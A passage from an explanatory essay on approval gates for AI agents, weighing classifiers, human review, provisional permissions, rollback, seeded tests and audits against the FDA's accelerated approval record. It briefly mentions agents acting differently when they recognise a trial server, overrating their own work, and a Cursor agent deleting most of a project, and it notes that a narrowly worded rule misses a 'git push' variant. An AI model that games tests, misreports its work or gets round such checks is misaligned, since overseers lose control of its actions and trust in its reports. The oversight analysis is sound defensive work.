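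Rules also depend on sorting each action into the right category. Yan built a system in which a language model did this from the descriptions of the agent's tools. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share it missed to 11% but raised the share it wrongly stopped to 7%.

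Rules and an automated check can work together. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a company can forbid an action outright, and no user request or classifier decision can override that. The company can also require a person's approval for an action, even in auto mode. But a rule can miss actions it was meant to cover if its wording is too narrow. For example, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, misses the same operation if the agent puts an extra option between the two words. A separate program that reads the whole command can catch this.

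### Which decisions still need a person?

Users still need to say what they meant. Running a command in a sandbox can show that it will delete shared branches, but only the user knows whether "clean up old branches" included them. The agent should ask, "Do you also want to delete the shared branches?" That question is probably easier to answer well than a request to approve a long command, just as people scrutinise plans more than commands.

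Auto mode also offers little protection from the user's own mistakes. Anthropic designed it so that a specific request overrides most blocks, though not the absolute prohibitions. *Ajar* (2026), a comparison of defences for AI agents, found that auto mode allowed every tested action when the instruction came in the user's message. So if a tired engineer tells the maintenance agent to delete the wrong database, auto mode may well allow it. To prevent this, the company would need to require a second engineer's approval for such deletions or set a rule that forbids the agent from making them.

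Someone also has to specify which systems are trusted and which are sensitive. By default, auto mode treats only the current project and its repository as trusted, and any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive. It cannot identify "archive2" as a live database unless someone lists it. The choice between one check and two also depends on how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to prevent one miss, which is a judgement for the people who live with the consequences.

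Anthropic still wants careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, but few testers in its own experiment were careful enough. An automated check could help by removing most routine requests and showing the reviewer the effects of the few that remain. None of these studies measured how well people judge such a short list, and people tend to miss rare dangers. Before relying on its reviewers for those decisions, the company should plant dangerous actions among the requests and measure how many the reviewers catch.

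## Does approving early and checking later work?

At every gate described so far, the gatekeeper decides before an action takes effect. A gatekeeper can also give provisional approval, which relies on partial evidence, requires more evidence later, and may be withdrawn if the results are bad. The FDA has approved drugs on these terms since 1992 through its accelerated approval programme. Fortune (2024) reports that the programme began to speed up HIV drugs and that 85% of its approvals now go to cancer drugs.

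### The terms of the bargain

A company testing a cancer drug may have to wait years to learn whether patients live longer. Accelerated approval lets it use a surrogate endpoint instead, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that the FDA considers "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The drug must treat a serious condition for which patients lack good options, and the company has to run a confirmatory trial. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if that trial goes well, and can withdraw it if the trial fails.

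*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the programme has brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner. But the early evidence is thin. The paper examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval, and the typical first trial had only 143 patients. Tumour response was the main measure in 84% of these trials, and 69% had no comparison group.

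The approval is less provisional than it sounds. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* points out that the FDA formally counts these drugs as fully approved from the first day. If the confirmatory trial is late or fails, the drug stays on sale until somebody acts to remove it.

### What happened to the drugs

Three studies have followed cancer drugs through the programme. They count each use of a drug, called an "indication", separately, so one drug may appear several times. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, focused on approvals more than five years old. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, also estimated how much longer patients lived. Tibau and colleagues covered the longest period.

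| Study | Years of approval | Indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2013–2017 | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Naci and colleagues | 2012–2020 | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 1992–2022 | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |

The FDA converted about three in five approvals to regular ones, but fewer than half were shown to help patients live longer or better. Of the 46 indications Liu and colleagues studied, 20 showed such a benefit, 19 showed none, and seven had no results after a median of 6.3 years. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46, so at least nine conversions came without proof of that benefit.

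This is possible because a confirmatory trial can also use a surrogate endpoint. Liu and colleagues looked at what the FDA relied on for all 48 conversions among approvals from 2013 to 2023:

| Main evidence for conversion | Indications |
|---|---|
| Patients lived longer | 19 |
| Patients went longer before the cancer grew or they died | 21 |
| Tumours shrank | 7 |
| None, because the trial was negative | 1 |

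A drug without proof of longer survival may still be useful. In the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff explains that later treatments can affect survival in slower cancers, so he would give more weight to quality of life in those cases. But a second trial that measures only tumour shrinkage leaves much the same doubt as the first. Differences over what counts as benefit may also explain why FDA staff reached a more favourable conclusion. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, they reviewed the programme's first 25 years and found that more than half of the cancer approvals had confirmed benefit.

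The confirmatory trial also often tests a different use of the drug. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different indication from the original, most often an earlier stage of treatment. That may help more patients, but it can leave open whether the drug works for its original use. Cliff also warns that the FDA loses much of its leverage once it converts an approval, because getting further trials finished or withdrawing the drug becomes harder.

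### A few large successes

Naci and colleagues estimated how much longer people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for those aged 65 and over, lived because of early access to cancer drugs. Between 2012 and 2020, about 179,000 of them took a cancer drug while its approval was provisional. Together they gained about 76,000 life-years, an average of five months each. Three of the 90 approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain, and 41 added no life-years.

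As with Vioxx, the total depends on very few drugs, although here those drugs are successes. The average drug is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy is good.

The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year, while American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value. The model includes only survival and assumes no gain from drugs that lack survival data, so it may understate the benefit. It also covers only older Americans and leaves out earlier successes. Naci and colleagues cite imatinib, an accelerated approval that improved outcomes for people with chronic myeloid leukaemia.

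Early approval does more good than harm, on average, when

(1 − *p*)*bT*₁ > *phT*₂

Here *p* is the chance that the drug does not work, *b* is the good that a working drug does each month, and *h* is the harm and expense of a useless one each month. *T*₁ is how many months sooner patients get a working drug, and *T*₂ is how many months a useless one stays in use before someone finds out and stops it. The formula assumes that the same number of patients take the drug either way.

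For breast cancer, Naci and colleagues found that the provisional period lasted 16.3 months on average for indications with a survival benefit and 36.4 months for those without. For early approval to be worthwhile at even odds that a drug works, a working drug would have to do 2.2 times as much good each month as a useless one does harm. If the two periods were equal, it would only have to do slightly more. Early approval that would otherwise be worthwhile can therefore do net harm if ineffective drugs stay in use for too long.

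Tibau and colleagues found a similar pattern across all cancers. Among drugs that converted to regular approval, those that lengthened life took a median of 2.15 years to convert, and the others took 3.70 years. They suggest that patients and doctors treat a late confirmatory trial as a warning sign.

### Makena and Aduhelm

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had given birth prematurely before. The FDA approved it on 3 February 2011, after a trial in which women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The trial had 463 participants, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. The trial was too limited to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one to find out.

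*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the second trial and the withdrawal proceedings that followed. The trial had nearly four times as many women as the first. It found no improvement in the babies' health and did not reproduce the original surrogate result, a reduction in premature births. On 5 October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena, and nine days later the drug's maker asked for a hearing. The agency took ten months to grant the hearing and another 14 to hold it.

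At the hearing, the drug company Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. FDA staff had searched the results for any group of women the drug helped and found none. The outside advisers voted 15 to 0 that the trial had not confirmed a benefit for babies. Fortune (2023) reports that Covis repeatedly tried to keep the drug on the market while it ran more studies. The FDA withdrew Makena and its generic copies on 6 April 2023 (Indian Health Service, 2023), 12 years after approving the drug and two and a half years after the agency's own staff had proposed withdrawal.

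Patients took the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm for two and a half years, but the trial that should have shown whether it helped them was never finished. The drug targets amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in June 2021, overruling its own advisers, who thought there was too little evidence of benefit. Medical Xpress' *Biogen pulls controversial Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm* (2024) reports that the manufacturer, Biogen, gave up the drug on 31 January 2024 to put more resources into a newer one, Leqembi. Biogen had begun the required confirmatory trial, but according to Alzforum's *Adieu to Aduhelm*, few people had enrolled, and the trial would stop in May.

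Leqembi also targets amyloid, but its provisional period lasted only six months. AJMC's *Biogen Abandons Aducanumab, Pivots Focus to Lecanemab for Alzheimer Disease* (2024) reports accelerated approval on 6 January 2023 and regular approval on 6 July 2023, after a trial confirmed the benefit. A gap this short is possible only if the confirmatory trial is almost complete at the time of early approval.

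### The 2022 reform and recent use

In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval or start within a set time afterwards. Congress also simplified the withdrawal process. An FDA spokesperson quoted by Medical Xpress (2024) expected the changes to let the agency withdraw drugs more quickly. The changes did not apply to Makena because, as Witten notes, Congress excluded withdrawals already in progress.

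Starting the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval probably saves time, but perhaps less than the 2.8-year difference that Tibau and colleagues found. Among drugs converted to regular approval, the median time from accelerated to regular approval was 2.78 years if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years if it was not. However, companies may start trials sooner for the drugs they have most faith in, and better drugs finish sooner anyway. The comparison also leaves out drugs still waiting for a decision.

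The FDA still uses the programme. In September 2026 it gave accelerated approval to iberdomide, combined with other drugs, for people with multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) who had already had at least one treatment (The Cancer Letter, *FDA grants accelerated approval to iberdomide combination for MM*, 2026). Craven (2025), in *Study*, describes an analysis of 50 non-cancer products approved through the programme between 2013 and 2024. Most of them also depended on surrogate endpoints.

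Some researchers think the FDA should use accelerated approval more. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* covers a July 2026 study, which found that most adult cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses on the basis of surrogate endpoints. When the FDA accepts a surrogate endpoint, accelerated approval is stricter than regular approval, which does not depend on a confirmatory trial.

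### What an agent would need

Provisional drug approval works best with a good early measure, a follow-up study already running, a deadline, and a regulator who can withdraw the approval. A company can set up the same conditions for an AI agent.

The best early measure of a security patch is how the server behaves. A program can check within minutes whether the machine restarts, the website loads and payments go through. The agent's own report is a poor substitute because models tend to overrate their work. Even good tests can miss flaws. A server could have passed all three checks after the PHP patch of October 2026, which was incomplete.

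The company should start the monitoring and save a copy of the server before the patch goes in. Otherwise the follow-up depends on somebody finding time for it after the patch is installed, when nobody is waiting for the answer. If the agent cannot make the copy, the patch should go through the ordinary gate.

Permissions can also expire. Permission to install one supplier's patches, for example, might lapse after 30 days unless the record justifies renewing it. Makena's approval, by contrast, continued until the FDA had finished making its case. Renewal should depend on how many patches failed and whether anyone skipped the follow-up checks. Just prompting someone to renew the permission would add little, because people readily click "approve". One drawback of expiry is that an urgent patch may arrive the day after a permission lapses. The patch should then go to a reviewer, as it would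 have without the permission.

Finally, a failed test should restore the saved copy automatically, and the agent should not be able to change the tests or cancel the rollback. A rollback can also do harm. For example, removing a security patch reopens the flaw it fixed. The company therefore needs to count the tests' false alarms as well as their misses.

Tests catch only the kinds of failure somebody anticipated, so the company also needs to audit patches after approving them. Suppose the agent wrote about 300 patches in a month, six were bad in ways the tests missed, and an engineer later examined a random tenth of the 300. The sample would include at least one of the six about 47% of the time. If the engineer noticed problems only as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the chance of finding one would be only 8%. The real chance should be higher because auditors have no agents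 waiting on them and can take longer, but the company would have to test its auditors to know.

### What a trial on a few servers is worth

A trial can take place on a copy, as in the Caper system, or on a small share of the real servers. Suppose the agent installs each routine patch on one server in 20, waits an hour, and then installs it on the rest unless a test fails. Suppose also that the tests catch 90% of bad patches within the hour and raise false alarms on 1% of sound ones.

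If the tests catch a bad patch, it does $500 of harm, a twentieth of the usual $10,000. If they miss it, it does the full $10,000. The average is $1,450 per bad patch. A sound patch costs $3.80 for the extra hour that the other servers wait, plus an average of $5 for false alarms. The other figures below come from the earlier examples.

| Method | Average cost if the patch is sound | Average cost if the patch is bad |
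|---|---|---|
| Install everywhere at once | $0 | $10,000 |
| Send to a perfect reviewer | $50 | $5 |
| Send to a reviewer who catches 13.6% | $50 | $8,645 |
| Install on one server in 20 first | $8.80 | $1,450 |
| Block | $500 | $0 |

Trying the patch on a few servers causes less harm than installing it everywhere immediately if the risk is above about 0.1%. It causes less harm than perfect review if the risk is below 2.8%, mainly because sound patches no longer wait ten hours. It always causes less harm than review by the weak reviewer. For urgent patches, where delay and refusal cause ten times as much harm, it is less harmful than both immediate installation and perfect review if the risk is between about 1% and 20%.

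These results depend on how many bad patches the tests catch. If the tests caught only half of the bad routine patches, a perfect reviewer would be cheaper for any patch with a risk above about 0.8%. The calculation also assumes that a bad patch on one server harms only that server, but malicious code could steal passwords from it and use them on the others. The company should therefore limit this method to suppliers it trusts.

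### Why a deletion does not qualify

Provisional approval needs a mistake to show up while there is still time to reverse it. The maintenance agent's actions differ widely on both points:

| Action | When a mistake is likely to show | How to reverse it | Provisional approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a patch on one server | Minutes or hours | Restore the saved copy | Yes |
| Restart one of several servers | Minutes | Send its traffic to the others | Yes |
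| Move old data to a holding area | When someone looks for it | Move it back | Yes |
| Delete data with no backup | Perhaps months later | Impossible | No |

Withdrawing a drug's approval helps because much of the harm would fall on patients who have not yet taken it, whereas a deletion does all its harm at once. Letting the agent's permission expire would prevent further deletions but would not restore the data, and an audit would only show what the company had lost. Deleting a twentieth of the records first would limit the damage only if someone noticed the mistake before the agent deleted the rest. But missing records rarely set off an alarm, and a year might pass before a customer asks for a deleted record.

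The company can often change the action so that it qualifies. The agent could move old data to a holding area that it can't empty, and a reviewer could decide after 30 days whether to delete the data. The company would have to pay for an extra month of storage. The delay protects against mistakes that someone would notice within the month, but not against losing tax records that the accountants open once a year.

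Restoring a saved copy can also erase later work, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's tests. On a patched server, this could erase customers' new orders, so the agent should save the software separately from the data. If a patch changes how the server stores orders, the company should treat it more like a deletion.

### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Tibau and colleagues counted 166 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs in three decades, and the maintenance agent installs more patches than that in three weeks. At that volume, the company can't assemble 15 experts to discuss each patch, but it can learn much faster how often patches of a given kind go wrong. Feedback on each patch is also faster, at least for failures that stop a server, whereas the FDA usually waits years for a confirmatory trial. Restoring a server can also undo most of the damage from a bad patch, while withdrawing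 Makena could not undo the injections that women had already had. These differences make provisional approval more promising for patches than it has been for drugs.

The comparison also depends on how much one approval covers. A drug's approval covers every dose that doctors prescribe for years. Permission to install one patch on one server covers a single act, so the damage from a wrong decision is limited. A standing rule that lets an agent run any Python command is much closer to a drug approval. The agent can repeat the same mistake thousands of times under that rule, so the rule needs an expiry date more than a one-time permission does.

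A drug also stays the same after approval. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) stresses that AI systems change with updates and behave differently in different settings, which makes their effects harder to evaluate. Regulators have ways to handle products that change. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) explains that in the EU and Britain, a drug company needs approval for a major change but only has to notify the regulator of a minor one. The FDA also lets makers of AI medical devices agree on a plan for future changes in advance.

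A company could apply the same rule to its agent. Replacing the underlying model would end every provisional permission and restart the trial period, while a new logo on the agent's control panel would need no review. Harder cases fall in between, such as rewording the agent's instructions, which looks minor but may change what the agent does. The company should rerun its tests after any such change.

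### Approving whole AI models

Some people have proposed an "FDA for AI" that would approve the most advanced models before their release. Each decision would cover every use of the model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether this could work. It defines approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

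They argue that drug approval depends on conditions that took decades to develop. The regulator can identify the molecule and the company, and see that trials are taking place. It also knows most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and has good methods for estimating how likely they are. Companies have a strong reason to cooperate because they will need approval for their next drug.

Advanced AI models fit these conditions poorly. Other developers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, which changes the risk and makes it unclear what the regulator has approved. Testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. The regulator may also be unable to enforce its rules on companies in other countries. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic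 risk. Without such indicators, a regulator would have no good equivalent of the surrogate endpoints used in accelerated approval.

Approving early and checking later may not work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. They also warn that the worst harms from AI could be hard to escape once they happen, and in that case withdrawing the model would come too late.

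They do not think the obstacles are permanent. Under a 1906 law, the US government could only inspect drugs already on sale and remove bad ones. Stricter laws followed in 1938 and 1962 as testing methods improved. Regulators could likewise learn from lighter rules for AI, such as mandatory incident reporting.

Most of these objections are weaker for a company supervising its own patching agent, because the company knows what each patch is, runs the tests itself and can stop the agent at any time. The concern about behaviour during tests still applies, since an agent that recognises a trial server may act differently there. Some audits should therefore cover ordinary work that the agent has no reason to think anyone will check.

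Other writers are more favourable to requiring approval for models. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that control over market entry makes drug companies comply, whereas large technology companies can budget for fines. *Certified Safe* (2024) also supports seriously considering approval, but only after significant preparatory work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a system would be legally sound. These are good arguments that a regulator could have the power to require approval and that companies would respect it, but they do not answer Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about whether the tests would be informative.

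*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that even the FDA's oversight of AI medical devices is weaker after approval, when monitoring relies heavily on manufacturers' reports, than before it. This is a serious weakness for provisional approval, which leaves so much of the checking until after the product is in use.

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The process is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

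The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise. It says the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, after the company widened access to them. Anthropic shut the models down, and Fable returned weeks later with new safeguards. The institute complains that nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. It opposes FDA-style approval of AI, but thinks a formal process would at least be more predictable and easier to challenge. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had still not published the testing framework it had finalised in August.

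Makena's withdrawal came with public reasons and a fair hearing but took two and a half years. The restrictions on Anthropic's models came quickly but without a published standard. A company can avoid both problems with its own agent by writing down, before the agent takes an action, which test results will trigger a rollback.

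## Why do gates loosen or tighten, and what evidence should move them?

A threshold rarely stays where it was first set. Accidents lead to calls for more caution, while deadlines, budgets and impatient users create pressure for speed. These pressures can be strong even when the threshold is right, so whoever owns it needs to know where they come from and what evidence would justify changing it.

### Who gets the blame

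When a drug's side effects kill a patient, the victim can be identified and the family may demand an inquiry. Deaths from delay are harder to attribute, because a patient who dies waiting for a drug usually dies of the disease, and nobody can be sure that the drug would have helped. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained in 1974 that he couldn't find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

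Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote the paper on an FDA for AI, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's authority rests on its reputation with doctors, companies, politicians and patients. Approving a harmful drug damages that reputation in public, and withdrawing the drug means admitting a mistake, so caution protects the agency as well as patients.

But people who are waiting can make themselves visible. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. Carpenter found in a 2002 paper that the agency approved drugs sooner for diseases with richer patient organisations and more press coverage. If that pattern holds, patients with less money and publicity behind them may wait longest, even when delay hurts them just as much.

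The same thing can happen inside a company. If an engineer approves a patch that takes the website down, the incident report will probably quote the approval, but if an attacker breaks in while a sound patch waits for approval, the report will be about the attacker. In the earlier example, waiting caused about one break-in every three months, but nobody could have said which break-ins those were.

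Suppose this engineer sets the threshold for routine patches, and feels the full cost of a bad patch but only a tenth of the cost of holding up a good one. The formula then gives a threshold of just under 0.1%, instead of 0.5%. The engineer is acting sensibly, given who gets blamed for what, but the company loses money on every review of a patch whose risk lies between the two thresholds.

### What reviewers do before a deadline

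The user-fee law of 1992 gave the FDA a strong reason to worry about lateness too. By 2008, company fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In return, the FDA promised to decide 90% of applications on time. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that everyone sees a missed deadline at once, whereas harm from a poor decision emerges slowly, if at all.

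The deadlines affected the timing of the FDA's decisions. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs. For the most urgent ones, which have a six-month deadline, the approval rate among drugs still under review was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen almost twelvefold. Before the law, the approval rate did not peak at six months.

It is much less certain whether the rush hurt patients. In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved just before a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it left the market for safety reasons or if the FDA added a "black box", its strongest warning, to the label.

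A day later, Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA could not replicate these numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. In July, Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, said that the FDA's records also lacked many, and published the raw data. The revised figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others.

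Those percentages are about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings could noticeably change the result. The two sides also seem to have sorted the drugs differently, since 88 out of 314 is far from a vast majority.

The 2012 study's safety analysis covered 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. It found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about three times the odds of a later black-box warning and almost seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. In *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA staff members Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis ignored obvious differences between the drugs. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

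RAPS describes another study by FDA officials, of more than 200 drugs, in which closeness to the deadline did not predict safety problems. But only 11 of those drugs left the market and 30 received new warnings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Drug regulation provides some evidence from outside this dispute. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied drug approvals around informal deadlines, such as the end of the year. They knew of no regulator with a formal year-end output target, yet almost 19% of approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved just before informal deadlines had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. The pattern was stronger in years when regulators had approved few drugs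 before December.

Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more complicated, or that companies had timed their applications to arrive then. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. However, reports of side effects are a crude measure, because widely used drugs attract more of them. Cohen and colleagues also could not measure how much the drugs helped patients, so they leave open whether the rush did more harm than good. It seems safe to conclude that deadlines change the timing of decisions. They plausibly make the decisions worse too, but this is unproven.

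A company that tells its reviewers to answer 90% of requests within ten minutes may create the same kind of rush, but it can measure the effect better than the drug researchers could. Difficult cases take longer, so a high error rate near the deadline might come from the cases themselves. To rule this out, the company could give reviewers the same seeded tests with either nine minutes or one minute left, chosen at random.

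Cohen and colleagues suggest putting some of the drugs approved in a busy period into a "holding tank" for a second review before the final decision. A company could do the same with hurried approvals of agent actions that can wait, such as deleting old data.

### Competitors and impatient users

Regulators face a kind of competition because people compare them by how many drugs they approve, and AI companies can lose customers. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro hated approval prompts, while the company's security and legal staff thought running without them was too dangerous. One engineer had started building a substitute that let a small model approve the routine 90% of actions, but he dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode.

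Competition can also reward safety, because a company that advertises its attack success rate has a reason to keep it low. In its announcement of the new default, Anthropic compares auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review. In the test that used hidden instructions, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, and none succeeded against Claude in auto mode. However, Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

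Users can also loosen a gate without asking anyone. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had done so by writing "allow" rules for shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

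The 62% figure probably overstates the problem because it includes people who silenced a prompt for one harmless command. The 25% figure is more worrying, although some of those sessions may have run in test environments where little could go wrong.

### When a looser gate protects more

A gate protects people only while it is on. Claude Code's first automated check catches 93.4% of dangerous actions alone and 83% with a second check added, but alone it also blocks about 20 times as many good actions. If that annoyed users so much that they switched it off in a quarter of their sessions, it would catch only 70% of dangerous actions overall, less than the looser two-check gate would catch if people left it on.

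The strict gate loses its advantage once people disable it in more than about 11% of sessions. This assumes that dangerous actions are equally common with the gate on or off. If people tend to disable it for their riskiest work, because it interrupts that work most, the gate would lose its advantage at a lower percentage.

Someone who turns off a safeguard because one kind of prompt annoys them may also lose protection against a different kind of harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a user of the programming tool Cursor who turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

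Of the paper's 290 reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, 158 describe confirmed harm. The rest describe attacks that someone demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone. In 80 reports, letting the agent act without step-by-step approval contributed to the problem. Among cases where it was known whether the user recovered the files, 40% involved some permanent loss. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

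That explanation is convincing, but we cannot tell from the reports how much riskier it is to work without prompts, because people seldom write a public report about a session in which nothing happened. Eighty of the 290 reports is 28%, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that began with checks off, but the two figures cover different tools and periods. Weak safeguards in the agent software were a more common cause, contributing to 218 of the reports.

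One way to keep people from disabling a gate is to have it request permission less often. The same paper presents YoloFS, a file system that sets an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. During the work, it prompts the user for permission only when the agent tries to access something sensitive, such as a secret key. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. However, the user has to read the final list of changes and could skim that too.

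Another way is to tighten the gate only where people want it tight. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode in every session but has set it not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright. The company with the maintenance agent should measure what share of the agent's work runs outside the gate. If that share rises after the company tightens a threshold, the change may have made the servers less safe.

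### What seeded tests can measure

Complaints and accidents show only the mistakes people notice, but to decide whether to move a threshold, the company needs to know how often its gate makes each kind of mistake. Seeded tests are the most direct way to measure a reviewer's detection rate. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was in effect a large seeded test, so its result is fairly precise. Allowing for chance, the true rate for such testers was probably between 12% and 16%.

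Smaller tests can still be useful. If the company's reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted commands, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, but across that range the threshold for a routine patch moves only from 0.7% to 0.5%. If they catch three of the 20, the rate could be anywhere from 3% to 38%, and the threshold anywhere from 14% to 1.3%. In that case, the company should work on finding a better check instead of a more exact threshold.

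The company can also plant harmless requests that look alarming, to find out how often reviewers refuse good actions. Both kinds of test have to look like real work, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The tests also cover only the dangers that somebody thought to plant.

### What a clean audit proves

To estimate how many real harmful actions get through, someone has to check a random sample of approved actions for harm, because a seeded test does not measure this. Auditors often find no harm in the sample, and statisticians interpret that result with a shortcut called the rule of three.

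Suppose a share *h* of approved actions is harmful. The chance that *n* randomly chosen ones are all harmless is

(1 − *h*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*hn*)

This falls to 5% when *hn* is about 3. After *n* audits without harm, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the harm rate is below 3/*n*. If it audits 3,000 approvals and finds no harm, the limit is 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that auditors notice every harmful action they examine. If they notice only half, the company needs 6,000 clean audits to reach the same limit. If they do no better than Anthropic's testers, it needs about 22,000. The auditor's skill matters more in some fields than in others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that software mistakes tend to show up quickly, while legal work needs a qualified person to check it.

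Finding one harmful action does not ruin an audit. It raises the limit by a little over half:

| Harmful actions found in 3,000 audits | Harm rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.26% |

An audit of approved patches measures only the harm that gets past the reviewer. If a careful reviewer has refused every bad patch, the audit will find nothing, and a manager may wrongly decide that the reviewer is unnecessary. To decide whether patches can skip review, the company needs to know how much harm they would cause without it, so it has to check all the patches the agent proposed, including those the reviewer refused.

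For routine patches, the threshold was 0.5%, so the company would need to check 600 proposed patches, two months of the agent's work, without finding a bad one. At five minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours and cost $3,000. If the true rate of bad patches is 0.1%, skipping the review would then save about $12,000 a month. The result holds only for patches like those in the sample, so the company would need new evidence for a new supplier or a new version of the agent.

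### Refused actions leave no evidence

Refused patches are hard to check because nobody finds out what they would have done. If the reviewer approves a bad patch, it may eventually break something, but a sound patch the reviewer refuses disappears from the records. If the company learns only from the patches it approved, every unpleasant surprise is a reason to tighten the gate, and it will rarely see a reason to loosen it.

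The drug studies have this gap as well. Carpenter and colleagues left out rejected drugs, partly because the FDA's data on them are incomplete. They note that rejecting a drug before the deadline often just sends the work back to the company, with much less risk to the FDA's reputation. Deadlines might therefore cause wrongful refusals too, but a study of approved drugs cannot detect them.

A count of refusals alone is not much help in deciding whether to loosen or tighten a gate. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May 2026 included a refusal by auto mode, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, and one Gusto engineer said that when auto mode stopped him, the reason made sense. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

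Lenders face the same problem, since a bank cannot see whether a person it turned down would have repaid. To find out, some lenders accept a small random share of the applicants they would normally refuse. A company can likewise allow a small random share of the agent actions it would normally refuse, if they are easy to reverse, or it can try the refused actions on a copy of the server.

Suppose that after an accident the reviewers become stricter and refuse 40 patches in a month. An engineer picks ten of these at random, installs them on a copy of the system, and finds that eight work. The best estimate is then that 80% of the refusals were wrong. If each wrong refusal costs $500, that comes to $16,000 a month. With only ten trials, the true cost could be anywhere from about $9,000 to $19,500, but even the lowest figure is useful to know. Some of the eight might still have caused trouble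 under real traffic.

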